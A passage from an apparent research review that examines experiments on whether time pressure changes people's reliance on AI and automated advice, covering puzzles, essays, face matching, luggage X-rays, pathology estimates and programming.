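With clocks, the lower overreliance did not significantly improve accuracy. Judgement-first participants scored 0.76 and advice-first participants 0.74. People who had already worked out an answer may have rejected good advice along with the bad. Judgement-first participants also took 14 seconds longer per alien. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI support for emergency medicine, takes these results as a sign that showing advice first may better balance accuracy and time under pressure.

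Whether it does depends on what an error costs. The table's averages can be turned into a rough tally for one 20-minute shift.

| Group | Aliens treated | Accuracy points earned | Bad recommendations followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice-first, no clocks | 16 | 12 | 2.6 |
| Advice-first, clocks | 29 | 22 | 6.9 |
| Judgement-first, clocks | 22 | 17 | 3.8 |

Showing the advice first under time pressure is easily the best arrangement if leaving an alien untreated is as bad as giving it the wrong medicine, but the worst if the wrong medicine does lasting harm and untreated aliens can wait. Accuracy per case does not reflect this difference. Time pressure lowered the accuracy of participants who saw the advice first by only three points, but it more than doubled the number of bad recommendations they followed in a shift.

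The puzzles may also have made judgement-first look less useful than it is elsewhere. One argument for asking people to judge first is that it interrupts quick, intuitive thinking. Swaroop and colleagues point out that unfamiliar logic puzzles may keep people thinking carefully anyway, so judging first would add less.

Earlier work by Noti and Chen found that people rely on advice more when they see it less often. Swaroop and colleagues found the same without clocks, where people in the mixed group overrelied more on their advice-first puzzles than people who always saw the advice first (p = 0.001). They found no such difference with clocks. The mixed group's overall overreliance rate was, if anything, lower with clocks than without (0.44 against 0.50), although in the first experiment it was higher with clocks (0.65 against 0.59). So the evidence that time pressure raises overreliance comes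 from people who saw the advice first on every case, and it may not apply to systems that show advice only occasionally.

### Heavy and light reliers

An average increase of 18 points could mean that everyone relied on the AI a little more, or that some people stopped checking while others didn't change. Swaroop and colleagues don't establish which happened, but they found large and stable differences between people. They split participants into two equal groups by overreliance rate. In the second experiment, a person's group in the first ten minutes predicted their group in the last ten, with and without clocks (p < 0.0001 in each case).

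Light reliers did better with the AI than either unaided people or the AI alone, but heavy reliers did not. This is partly true by definition, because following bad advice lowers accuracy. Swaroop and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison, sorting people by the first half of the shift and scoring them on the second. The pattern held, except that for light reliers who saw advice first without clocks, the advantage over unaided people was now only marginally significant (p = 0.06).

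They then tested whether heavy and light reliers needed different kinds of help under time pressure, using the mixed group, whose members had seen every form of advice. On hard puzzles, heavy reliers were right 55% of the time when the advice came first and 70% when they judged the puzzle before seeing it, though judging first slowed them down. Light reliers were about equally accurate either way and faster with advice first. This suggests making only heavy reliers judge first, and only on hard cases.

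The 15-point gain is an exploratory finding based on few answers. The mixed group with clocks had about 46 people. If half were heavy reliers and each treated about 22 aliens, each of the two percentages comes from about 85 puzzles.

There seems to be no direct replication of either team's main result. The closest study is a follow-up by Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025), *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, which used the same puzzles and timers. All its participants saw the timers, so it can't show whether time pressure raises overreliance, but it does add to what is known about heavy reliers.

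In the follow-up's first experiment, with 147 people, the researchers planted a wrong recommendation in every fourth puzzle during the first ten minutes. Two of these were enough to classify people as heavy or light reliers with 92% accuracy. In the second half of the shift, heavy reliers who always saw the advice first took 26 seconds per puzzle and scored 3 points below the AI, while light reliers took 46 seconds and scored 8 points above it.

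Heavy reliers also reported putting in less effort and feeling less pressure than light reliers. If feeling rushed made people rely on the AI, one might expect the heaviest reliers to feel the most rushed. Perhaps relying on the AI relieved the pressure, or perhaps these people cared less about the task from the start and the clocks never bothered them. They answered the questions only after the shift, so the data fit both explanations. If the second is right, giving them more time would do little.

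The follow-up does not support making heavy reliers judge first. Swaroop and colleagues reanalysed the mixed group's data from the earlier experiment to choose the best form of advice for each type of person, this time also accounting for whether the AI was certain. The resulting rule showed heavy reliers the advice first when the AI was certain and withheld it when the AI was uncertain. In the follow-up's second experiment, this kind of personalised advice made heavy reliers more accurate. But the rule treated the AI as uncertain exactly when its recommendation was wrong, and no real system can identify its own errors that reliably.

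### Decision time and chatbot advice

*Raising the Stakes* (2025) set no time limit and measured how long people chose to take. People rejected both wrong and right advice more often when they took longer to decide. The extra time may not have caused the rejections. Someone who doubts the AI has to work out another answer, which takes longer than agreeing, so doubt could explain both the delay and the disagreement. When Rastogi and colleagues assigned the time at random, extra seconds did not make people more likely to reject the AI's ordinary predictions, most of which were right.

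All of these experiments used an AI that gives one short answer per case, but Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, tested a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and set a deadline for a whole task. They asked 393 people to play a city councillor and write an essay for or against a company's offer to clean up water it had polluted, using seven documents of uneven quality. People had either 10 or 30 minutes, compared with the roughly 20 minutes people took in a pilot without a limit. Some could use the chatbot throughout, some only in the first third of the time, some only in the last third, and some not at all.

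The essays earned points mainly for valid arguments and references to the documents.

| Chatbot access | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third only | 3.80 | 4.51 | 0.71 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.22 |
| Last third only | 1.86 | 5.77 | 3.91 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 | 3.01 |

With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start scored highest, and with 30 minutes they scored lowest. This reversal was statistically significant (p < 0.001 for the interaction). However, with 10 minutes, neither group that started with the chatbot scored significantly higher than people without one, and with 30 minutes, no two groups differed significantly.

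The last column bears most directly on anchoring. Twenty more minutes helped people far less if they had started with the chatbot. Zhi and colleagues also counted the valid arguments in each essay that had not appeared in the chatbot's replies. The longer deadline added about two of these arguments for people who had started on their own, but only 0.28 for people with early access to the chatbot and 0.07 for people with access throughout. Those with early access lost the chatbot after ten minutes and had twenty more to think for themselves, but they seem to have stayed close to what it had already given them.

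This differs from the result with the student records, where longer time limits helped people depart from an answer they had already seen. The tasks may explain the difference. A participant who looked again at a student's record could find that it contradicted the AI's prediction. In the essay task, the chatbot's points were mostly sound, and Zhi and colleagues found no case in their tests where it misreported a document. Participants could improve on its answer only by adding arguments, and little on the screen showed that any were missing.

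## Experiments that limit how long people can look at the evidence

In the student and alien experiments, participants had a single time limit for reading the case, taking in the AI's answer and making a decision. Other researchers have limited only the time people get to look at the evidence, and one team also varied how long participants had to revise after seeing the AI's answer.

People judge less well on their own when they have less time to look at the evidence, and they might then rely more on the AI. If the time limit applies to revising their answer instead, they might stick with what they already thought.

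### Two, five or ten seconds to compare two faces

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) asked 129 people in the United States whether pairs of photographs showed the same person or different people. An officer makes the same judgement when comparing a traveller with a passport photo. Untrained people typically get 20% to 30% of such pairs wrong.

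Each participant judged 78 pairs of face photographs, a third of them shown for 2 seconds, a third for 5 and a third for 10. After the photographs disappeared, participants chose "same" or "different" and rated their answer as a guess, probable or definite. They then saw their answer beside that of a facial recognition system and gave a final answer without seeing the faces again. Only the viewing time was limited, and participants could take as long as they liked over both answers.

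Hua and colleagues simulated the system using the output of a real face-recognition network. The network had classified all 78 pairs correctly, and they reversed its answer on six pairs whose scores lay closest to the boundary between "same" and "different". The simulated system was therefore right 92.3% of the time, with two errors at each viewing time. The researchers told participants this figure at the start.

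In this design, every person gave an unaided answer at every time limit, and participants had a correct figure for how good the AI was. The earlier experiments by Rastogi and colleagues and by Swaroop and colleagues each lacked at least one of these features.

Accuracy rose from 65.3% on first answers to 78.9% on final ones. The table breaks this down by viewing time. Hua and colleagues report final accuracy at each limit and the average of first and final accuracy, and the first-answer figures are calculated from those.

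| Viewing time | First answer right | Final answer right | Gain (points) | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 14.8 | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 13.8 | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 12.2 | 14.8% |

People gained significantly more from the advice after a 2-second look than after a 10-second look, and they changed their answers significantly more often. Both differences were small, at under three percentage points. First answers were nearly five points worse after the shorter look. The advice closed about half of that gap, leaving final answers about two points worse.

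The limits were fairly mild. People with no time limit usually take five or six seconds over such a pair, so ten seconds was more than most would have used. In an earlier experiment that Hua and colleagues describe, accuracy was about 60% when faces appeared for a fifth of a second, but close to 90% both at two seconds and with no limit. Untrained people evidently get most of what they can from a pair of faces within two seconds.

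### Why people changed more answers after a short look

The paper's title says that time pressure increases reliance, which is true if reliance is measured by counting changed answers. But people also had more opportunities to change their answers after a short look. Almost nobody switches away from an answer the system agrees with, and a person who is wrong more often will disagree more often with a system that is nearly always right. Hua and colleagues make this point too.

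Dividing the number of changed answers by the number of wrong first answers roughly estimates how often people switched when they disagreed with the system. This rate was nearly constant, at 48% for 2 seconds, 49% for 5 seconds and 46% for 10 seconds. These figures could be off by a few points because some disagreements came from the system's errors rather than the person's. More than half of the extra switching at 2 seconds seems to have come from more frequent disagreement, so the advice itself probably had little additional influence.

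Participants also had little more reason to adopt the system's answer after a short look than after a long one. If their errors were independent of the system's, the system was right in 88% of disagreements at 2 seconds and 85% at 10 seconds. Someone who knew only these odds would have switched every time at every limit and scored 92.3%. Participants' main mistake was trusting the system too little, since they kept their own answer in about half of the disagreements even though they knew how accurate it was.

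The confidence ratings help explain this. The next table combines all three viewing times and again uses wrong first answers as a stand-in for disagreements.

| First answer rated as | First answer right | Switches to the system's answer, per 100 wrong first answers |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | 57.1% | 70 |
| Probable | 63.2% | 43 |
| Definite | 73.9% | 25 |

People followed the system mostly when they felt unsure. But their definite answers were wrong about a quarter of the time, so feeling sure was not a good reason to disregard the system. By the same calculation as before, the system was right in about 81% of the cases where it contradicted a definite answer.

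Hua and colleagues also found that confidence was much the same at all three viewing times, although accuracy differed. This may be why the rate of switching hardly changed. People who had several seconds less to look were somewhat less accurate but felt almost as sure, and people tended to take the advice when they felt unsure. A hurried person can defer sensibly only if she notices that hurrying has made her less accurate.

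Weak evidence can have a similar effect without time pressure. Hua and colleagues describe an earlier face-matching study by Barragan and colleagues in which people shifted their confidence further towards the system's answer when the faces wore surgical masks. A mask hides half the face however long people look, so the larger shift must come from what they could see rather than from time pressure.

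### When the system was wrong

Hua and colleagues predicted that people would accept more of the system's errors after a short look. To test this, they compared first and final accuracy on the six pairs where the advice was wrong. Wrong advice lowered accuracy at every viewing time, but the fall was not significantly larger at 2 seconds (p = 0.29 for the interaction).

The fall looks more dependent on time when expressed as a share of people's right first answers. On these pairs, people abandoned 44% of those answers at 2 seconds, 45% at 5 seconds and 31% at 10 seconds. The statistical test compared falls in percentage points, which were closer together because people with a short look had fewer right answers to lose.

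These results rest on very little data. The AI made two errors per viewing time, so each person had at most two chances to resist bad advice at each limit, and a chance counted only if their first answer was right. Over the whole experiment, people changed 138 right first answers to wrong ones. An experiment of this size could easily fail to detect an increase from 31% to 44%, which would matter a good deal at a border. Hua and colleagues acknowledge this and call for a study with more trials.

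The choice of pairs limits the test further. The researchers reversed the system's answer where the network's scores were least clear. This is realistic, because real systems probably make most of their errors there, but those pairs were also hard for people. The reported falls and the 138 lost answers together imply that first answers on these pairs were right only about 45% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Few participants can have had firm grounds for overruling the system, and most had few correct judgements for its advice to override. In the study by Rastogi and colleagues, by contrast, participants had the knowledge to spot the planted errors.

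Time pressure did increase another measure, the overreliance rate, because that rate also includes mistakes people had already made alone. Accuracy on these pairs, averaged over first and final answers, fell significantly as viewing time shortened (p < 0.001). The published figures imply that people ended with the system's wrong answer about three-quarters of the time after a 2-second look and about two-thirds of the time after 10 seconds.

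People therefore caught fewer of the system's errors when they had less time to look, even though the advice may not have influenced them any more. That drop matters to an airport that wants to know how many impostors get through. The relevant measure of anchoring is the number of right answers people gave up, and the experiment is inconclusive on that.

### An earlier experiment and other limits

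Hua and colleagues had already run one preregistered experiment with the same aim, using a different set of faces from the short form of the Glasgow Face Matching Test 2. The effects were in the predicted direction, but none was significant despite a large sample. The researchers attributed this to unexpectedly high accuracy on first answers, which left little room for the advice to help, so they chose harder pairs for the next experiment.

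The explanation is plausible and fits the account above, in which people switch more because they are wrong more often. If they are rarely wrong, a shorter look produces few extra disagreements and so few extra switches. The explanation also means the published effect depends on using a task that people do badly. Only one of the two experiments found a significant difference, of about three points, which is modest support for the claim that time pressure increases reliance.

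The photographs were also gone by the time participants learned that the system disagreed with them, so they could only consult their memory of two strangers' faces. An officer at a passport desk can treat disagreement as a signal to look again more carefully, and might have time to, given the 40 to 70 seconds per passenger that some authorities report as a target. Because participants couldn't do this, the experiment probably understates how well people can correct errors when the evidence stays in front of them, though they might not take the second look.

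### Time to look and time to revise

Cao and colleagues varied both kinds of time in a spatial reasoning task and a task in which people estimated the number of objects in an image. Participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's suggestion and then gave a final answer.

Giving participants less time to look at the evidence affected their use of the AI differently depending on the task. Giving them less time to revise their answers consistently made them follow the AI's suggestions less often, which is the opposite of what most people would expect. Swaroop and colleagues, summarising this work, likewise say that time pressure can raise or lower reliance, depending on the task and the stage at which it occurs.

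Here, extra time to think brought people closer to the AI, which counts against the view that people rely on AI when they have no time to think. The result fits a judgement-first design, in which people adjust from their own answer. Cao and colleagues found that participants generally stuck to their first responses.

Suppose someone estimates that a photograph shows 80 birds, the AI then says 120, and with unlimited time she would settle on 100. If each second of thought closes half of the remaining distance, she reaches 90 after one second and 97.5 after three. A one-second limit therefore leaves her closer to her own estimate than she would be with unlimited time. If the AI's 120 had instead been on screen from the beginning and she had started from there, she would have come down only to 110 after one second. She would still be ten birds away from 100, but the same limit would have left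 her closer to the AI's estimate.

People can't move a yes-or-no answer partway toward the advice, but a short time for revision can still make them more likely to keep their first answer. To switch, a person has to read the advice, notice that it conflicts with her answer, decide which to believe and enter a new answer. If time runs out before she finishes, her first answer stands.

That depends partly on how the screen works. If a person's first answer stays selected until they change it, they keep that answer when time runs out. If the screen instead filled in the AI's answer and asked for confirmation, accepting the advice would be easy, and a short deadline might increase reliance on it. The order of presentation and the default answer could therefore matter as much as the time limit.

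Cao and colleagues also report that participants had more "agency" on tasks that engaged them more logically. Someone who has reasoned her way to an answer knows why she gave it and may recheck a particular step when the AI disagrees, whereas someone who glanced at a crowd and guessed 80 has little basis for defending that guess if the AI confidently estimates 120. This could partly explain why time limits had so little effect on people who solved the alien puzzles before seeing the AI's answer, although those limits covered solving the puzzle as well as revising the answer.

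Protecting first answers is only useful if they are good. In the face-matching experiment, participants had unlimited time to revise, and they changed 1,513 first answers from wrong to right after correct advice and 138 from right to wrong. A revision period too short for any change would have prevented the 138 mistakes but also the 1,513 corrections, or about eleven corrections lost for every mistake avoided. With a less accurate AI or more capable people, preventing revision could avoid more mistakes than it loses corrections.

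The finding on revision time covers suggestions in general, so it doesn't establish that a short revision makes people better at spotting errors. People who follow more suggestions could be accepting more good advice, more bad advice or both. The finding also shows that "less time" is too vague a description, because an employer who halves the time allowed for each case shortens both the time to look at the evidence and the time to revise, and the two changes may partly cancel out.

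### Aids for finding targets in images

Before the current interest in AI, psychologists studied automated aids under time pressure, mostly with visual search tasks, in which people look for a target in a cluttered image. The aids indicated whether a target was present, much as the facial recognition system indicates whether two faces match.

One line of this work began with *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure* (Rice, Hughes and colleagues, 2008), which Rosbach and colleagues cite as evidence that time limits increase dependence on automation. In a related experiment, *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, participants looked for targets in a simulated drone task with an automated aid. The researchers varied the time available and the aid's reliability. Participants with less time to evaluate the aid's recommendations depended on it more, which improved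 overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and harmed it when the aid was unreliable.

That last result is useful because the experiment varied the AI's quality, which most of the experiments with AI advice have not done. It suggests that hurried people didn't reduce their reliance enough when the aid was poor, but it doesn't prove this, since hurried people would do worse with or without an aid.

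A follow-up, *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, summarises what Rice and Keller found in 2009 with a highly reliable aid. Operators with plenty of time tended to ignore the aid's recommendations and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they tended to comply and did as well as the aid or better. Time pressure improved their performance because it made them less likely to overrule an aid that was usually right.

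The follow-up varied how hard the target was to find and suggests that, as one would expect, time pressure helps only with difficult targets. Even a hurried person will spot an easy target, so deferring to the aid means giving up a good judgement. She loses little by deferring when the target is nearly invisible, because a brief search is unlikely to find it.

A simple formula shows how much the extra compliance has to achieve. If a person gives up her own answer in a share s of disagreements, and is as likely to do so when the aid is wrong as when it is right, then

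final accuracy = s × (aid's accuracy) + (1 − s) × (own accuracy)

Suppose an aid is right 95% of the time and an unhurried operator is right 80% of the time. If she accepts the aid's answer in 30% of disagreements, her final accuracy is 84.5%. If time pressure lowers her own accuracy to 70%, she has to accept the aid's answer in 58% of disagreements to reach 84.5% again. Compliance therefore has to nearly double before time pressure improves her accuracy, which helps explain why other researchers have not found a benefit. In the face-matching experiment, people accepted the aid's answer about as often with 2 seconds as with 10, and their final answers were slightly worse with 2.

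### What happened in the luggage-screening experiments

In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2020) ran two experiments in which people inspected X-rays of luggage. Some worked alone, some had a highly reliable aid and some had one of low reliability. Everyone had 9 seconds to inspect some images and 4.5 seconds for others. The aid gave its advice before the person's inspection in one experiment and after it in the other.

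When the advice came first, the shorter time limit made people perform worse whether or not they had an aid. When the advice came after the inspection, the shorter limit harmed only the people working alone. Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

Recent papers draw opposite conclusions from this research. Rosbach and colleagues cite Rieger and Manzey as evidence that reliance falls in time-critical situations, while Hua and colleagues describe higher reliance under time pressure in luggage screening. But the luggage study's main results are about how well people performed, and reliance has to be inferred from them.

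The formula above gives some idea of what they could imply. Suppose the aid is right 90% of the time, people alone are right 80% of the time after a long look and 70% after a short one, and people who disagree with the aid adopt its answer half the time.

| What aided people do under time pressure | Share of disagreements in which they yield | Aided accuracy, long look | Aided accuracy, short look |
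|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on the aid less | 25% | 85% | 75% |
| Rely on it as before | 50% | 85% | 80% |
| Rely on it more | 75% | 85% | 85% |

If aided performance really fell as far as unaided performance when the advice came first, people must have relied on the aid less under time pressure. If aided performance really held steady when the advice came afterwards, they must have relied on the aid more. Each experiment could therefore support one of the opposing citations.

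Neither inference is reliable, though. People who rely on the aid exactly as before would lose five points where unaided people lose ten, and an experiment could easily fail to distinguish a five-point loss from a ten-point loss, or from no loss. The formula also assumes that people are no better than chance at picking which advice to reject. The luggage study supports Rieger and Manzey's narrower conclusion that an aid can reduce the effect of time pressure on performance, but only if people inspect the image before they see the aid's advice.

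The order may matter because it affects how people search. A screener who already knows that the aid has found nothing may search a bag less thoroughly, or only to confirm the aid's result. She then contributes less of her own, and a shorter time limit reduces that contribution further. A screener who inspects first has to search as if she were alone, so the aid's later advice adds to a full attempt. In the face-matching experiment, the advice also came second and likewise offset part of the loss caused by the short look.

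Readers may also confuse two papers on time pressure by Rieger and Manzey, because either might be cited as "2022". The luggage study appeared online in 2020 and in a journal issue in 2022. *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support* appeared online in 2022 and in print in 2024, and it measured something closer to reliance.

In the study by Hua and colleagues, people searched for target letters in a simulated medical task. They searched less under time pressure and also when they had the aid. The aid offset the harm that time pressure did to people working alone, although people with the aid still did worse than the aid could do by itself. The reduced search is the better evidence for increased reliance, because it shows what people did before answering.

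People with less time will search less whether or not they trust the aid, so a drop in searching under a tight limit is partly due to the limit itself. To show that time pressure makes people rely on an aid, an experiment has to find that the aid reduces searching more when time is short than when it is plentiful. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, by Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), people had 5 or 10 seconds to uncover each X-ray image bit by bit with the mouse. On half of the trials, they had an aid that was right 85% of the time. The researchers could therefore compare how much of each image people uncovered before deciding, with and without the aid, at each time limit.

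The table sets the main experiments side by side.

| Experiment | What the researchers limited | When the advice appeared | Reliance with less time | Wrong advice with less time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues | Viewing the faces: 2, 5 or 10 seconds | After a first answer | More changed answers, but a similar rate of switching per disagreement | No significant rise in right answers given up; more final answers matching the system's errors |
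| Cao and colleagues, short look | Time before the first answer | After a first answer | Depended on the task | Result covers right and wrong advice together |
| Cao and colleagues, short revision | Time to weigh the suggestion | After a first answer | Lower | Result covers right and wrong advice together |
| *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* | Time to evaluate the aid's recommendation | Before the decision | Higher | Worse performance with an unreliable aid |
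| Rieger and Manzey, luggage, advice first | Inspecting the X-ray: 4.5 or 9 seconds | Before the inspection | Unclear; performance fell with and without the aid | Result covers right and wrong advice together |
| Rieger and Manzey, luggage, inspection first | Inspecting the X-ray: 4.5 or 9 seconds | After the inspection | Unclear; performance fell only without the aid | Result covers right and wrong advice together |

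## Experiments with professionals and with longer work tasks

Most participants in the experiments so far were members of the public doing tasks that were new to them. Professionals have more knowledge to check an AI's answer against, so a time limit might affect them less. Much professional work also takes hours rather than seconds, and checking a single answer can take several minutes.

### Ten seconds per tissue image

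The main evidence on professionals comes from 28 pathology experts who estimated tumour cell percentages, first alone and then with an AI. Three papers analyse the same answers, so agreement between them is not replication. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) counts the negative consultations. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) examines confirmation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach and colleagues) adds anchoring, experience and confidence.

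The group consisted of 25 pathologists, two residents and one non-physician who worked with such samples. Fifteen of them had more than 15 years of experience. Estimating the share of tumour cells is part of their routine work, because a genetic test on a sample with too few tumour cells can miss a mutation. The share is hard to estimate by eye because it depends on the number of cells rather than the area they cover, and cells differ a good deal in size.

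The AI was a working image-recognition model. Its estimates were highly accurate for about half of the 20 images and much too high or much too low for the rest. In the second round, its estimate appeared beside each image from the start.

For half of the images in each round, a bar counted down ten seconds. Rosbach and colleagues had calculated that entering an estimate would take about seven seconds, but people in a pilot found that too short, so the researchers set the limit to the fastest pilot participant's average time. The image and the AI's estimate blurred after three-quarters of the countdown, or about 7.5 seconds. Experts could still submit an answer after time ran out.

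| Measure | No time limit | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, unaided (percentage points) | 13.55 | 15.29 |
| Average error, with AI (percentage points) | 11.74 | 12.23 |
| Negative consultations | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those consultations (percentage points) | 19.42 | 27.79 |
| Normalised weight of advice | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Regression weight on own first estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
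| Regression weight on AI's estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |

The experts were more accurate with the AI (p < 0.01). The unaided round always came first, so practice could explain some of that gain. The fixed order of rounds does not affect the comparison between time conditions, because both rounds included both conditions, in an order that varied from person to person.

The countdown made unaided estimates slightly worse (p = 0.045), but Rosbach and colleagues used a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about p = 0.09. With the AI, the countdown made estimates only half a point worse. The difference between the two effects was far from significant (p = 0.46), so it is not good evidence that the AI protected the experts from the effect of hurrying.

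### Right answers that became wrong

In 67 of the 560 aided judgements, an expert moved their estimate across the 25% threshold to agree with the AI. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in the other 38, so negative consultations made up about 7% of all aided judgements. Although the experts' estimates moved closer to the truth on average, these switches introduced more errors at that threshold than they corrected.

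The 7% is within the 6% to 11% range that Goddard and colleagues found in their review of other medical fields. But the AI may not have caused all 38 mistakes. Some estimates might have crossed the threshold on a second look anyway, and nobody repeated the task without AI to show how many.

Negative consultations were equally frequent with and without the countdown, but this doesn't rule out an effect. With 19 events in each condition, the 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly 4 percentage points fewer to 4 points more, so the countdown could have raised the rate from 7% to 11%. An experiment of this size would reliably detect an increase only if the rate nearly doubled. The experts without the countdown also made better unaided estimates, so they may have had more correct answers to lose. If so, equal counts would mean that the experts under time pressure lost a slightly higher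 share of theirs.

Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made negative consultations more severe, because the average error in them rose from 19 points to 28. The data are too limited to support this firmly. Errors varied widely within each group, with standard deviations of 17 and 21 points, and the researchers ran no significance test. Assuming the cases are independent, the published figures give a 95% interval for the change in average error that runs from a decrease of about 4 points to an increase of about 21. The size of these errors also depends on how wrong the AI was about each image, so a few images with very poor advice could produce much of the difference.

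The weight experts gave the AI in these 38 cases rose from 0.58 to 0.65, which would fit with hurried people relying more on bad advice. This difference is even smaller relative to its spread.

### Whether the experts were more anchored

The stronger result, which covers all the images, is that the normalised weight of advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54 (p = 0.017, 95% interval for the increase about 0.01 to 0.11). This measure compares how far an expert moved with how far they still were from the AI's estimate. The two earlier papers give 0.49 and 0.55 for the same data.

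The regression shows a similar shift. When the AI's estimate was 10 points higher, the expert's final estimate was 4.1 points higher without the countdown and 4.8 points higher with it. Rosbach and colleagues take this as evidence that time pressure strengthens anchoring, but they fitted a separate model to each condition and did not test the difference between them.

Part of the rise could be an artefact of estimates that vary more when people hurry. Suppose a pathologist first estimates 40%, the AI gives 60%, and she ignores it, but her second estimate is 8 points above or below her first. Ending at 48% gives a normalised weight of 0.40 and ending at 32% gives 0.22, so the average is 0.31 even though the AI had no influence on her. If the countdown increases her variation to 9 points, about an eighth more and similar to the increase in the experts' unaided error, the average rises to 0.34.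 This would account for half of the observed rise.

The regression has a related weakness. A pathologist's estimates will tend to rise and fall with the AI's even if she ignores it. If she makes her first estimate in ten seconds, it predicts her second one less well, so the regression would give less weight to her first estimate and more to the AI's, as it did here.

Even if the experts did rely more on the AI under the countdown, they may have been right to. The AI's estimate was closer to the truth than the expert's unaided one in 297 cases and further away in 234, so the two were about equally accurate. One rule for combining independent estimates weights each in inverse proportion to its squared error. If the AI's typical error equalled that of an unhurried expert, its weight under this rule would be 0.50 without the countdown. With the countdown, the expert's own error grew from 13.55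 to 15.29 points, which would raise the AI's weight to 0.56. The measured weights were 0.48 and 0.54. The rule assumes that the expert and the AI make unrelated errors, which is doubtful when they look at the same image, but the calculation shows that an increase of this size needn't be a bias.

Experts also seem to have followed good advice more than bad. The regression weight on the AI's estimate was 0.74 when the AI was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. Some of this gap would appear even if they ignored the AI, since looking at the image again also tends to bring people closer to the truth. Rosbach and colleagues did not split these figures by time condition. Doing so would show whether hurried experts became worse at telling good advice from bad, which matters more than whether they moved further toward the AI's estimates on average.

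### When the expert and the AI make the same mistake

Negative consultations leave out cases where the expert was already wrong and the AI reinforced the mistake, which Rosbach and colleagues examined separately. The AI's regression weight was 0.60 when its wrong estimate lay within 15 points of the expert's own wrong estimate, on the same side of the truth, and 0.43 when the two estimates lay further apart. Experts gave the AI more weight when it supported an error they had already made.

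The researchers expected time pressure to strengthen this confirmation bias, but they report that it weakened the bias. In cases where the expert and the AI erred in the same direction, 0.65 points of every original point of disagreement remained at the end without the countdown, compared with 0.56 with it.

Those numbers could arise without confirmation bias. A person who always gives the AI's advice a weight of 0.35 will keep 65% of the original distance from it, and one who always gives it 0.44 will keep 56%, whether or not the advice suits them. The apparent weakening of the bias may therefore be the higher weight of advice measured in another way. The comparison between near and distant advice does test for confirmation bias, but it combines hurried and unhurried judgements.

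### Experience and confidence

Experts with more years in the field relied less on the AI. Rosbach and colleagues sorted them into four bands, from under five years to over 15, and weight of advice was 0.06 lower with each step up (95% interval 0.02 to 0.09). That adds up to 0.18 from the bottom band to the top, three times the effect of the countdown. However, only two people were in the bottom band and three in the band from 10 to 15 years, so the result depends mainly on comparing the other two bands, which had 8 and 15 people. Rosbach and colleagues cite an earlier study by Dreiseitl and Binder in which less experienced physicians were also more likely to revise a diagnosis that a decision aid contradicted.

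People who rely less on AI don't necessarily judge better. An experienced pathologist may have good reason to trust her own eye, or she may be ignoring advice that would have helped. She may also be more consistent from one look to the next, which would lower her measured weight of advice even if the AI influenced her as much as anyone else. Knowing about AI also doesn't seem to be enough to protect people from wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which wrong model advice misled physicians trained in AI literacy.

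On a five-point scale, each extra point of confidence in the unaided estimate went with a weight of advice 0.03 lower (p = 0.050), while each extra point of confidence in the aided estimate went with a weight 0.08 higher (p < 0.001). The first relationship is consistent with people taking advice when they feel unsure, as they did in the face-matching experiment.

The link between confidence and closeness to the AI's estimate could mean that confident people stop checking the AI, but agreement with the AI could easily have raised their confidence instead, since experts rated their confidence after submitting an estimate. In the analysis of shared mistakes, confidence averaged 3.87 when the AI's estimate was close to the expert's own mistaken estimate and 3.24 when the two were more than 15 points apart.

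The countdown hardly changed how confident the experts felt with the AI's help. Their confidence averaged 3.65 without the countdown and 3.63 with it. They may not have noticed that hurrying made them less accurate, or the AI's support may have made up for it.

The analysis of experience and confidence found that veterans relied on the AI less than newcomers overall. It left out time pressure, so it doesn't show whether this difference holds when people are rushed.

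### One hour or four to build a program

The measures used for pathologists track whether a person accepts or rejects a single answer, so they don't apply to a programmer working with an AI. *Offloading Score* (Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure how much of the work a person hands over. The researchers recruited 40 experienced freelance developers in the United States to build a small web application, such as a break timer or a recipe finder, and randomly assigned them a time limit of one or four hours. Participants could use any AI tools, and most mainly used Claude or ChatGPT.

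Software recorded their keystrokes, clicks and screens, and a language model turned the recording into a list of steps. For each step that involved AI, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then wrote out the steps an average person would have needed without it. The offloading score is the share of steps saved:

offloading score = (steps needed without AI − steps actually taken) / steps needed without AI

If a programmer took 150 steps and would have needed 250 without AI, the score is 100/250, or 0.40.

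| Measure | One hour | Four hours | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offloading score | 0.451 | 0.308 | 0.018 |
| Share of code attributed to AI | 0.152 | 0.052 | 0.072 |
| Self-reported mental demand (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 3.56 | 0.881 |
| Steps involving AI | 17 | 18 | – |
| Steps without AI | 132 | 157 | – |
| AI output reused directly | 25.6% | 11.9% | – |
| AI output rejected | 15.6% | 22.8% | – |

Programmers with one hour used the AI about as often as those with four, but they seem to have asked for larger pieces of work and pasted in more of its output. Shorter workflows alone would not explain the gap in scores, because if the AI had saved 100 steps in both groups, the scores would have been about 0.40 and 0.36.

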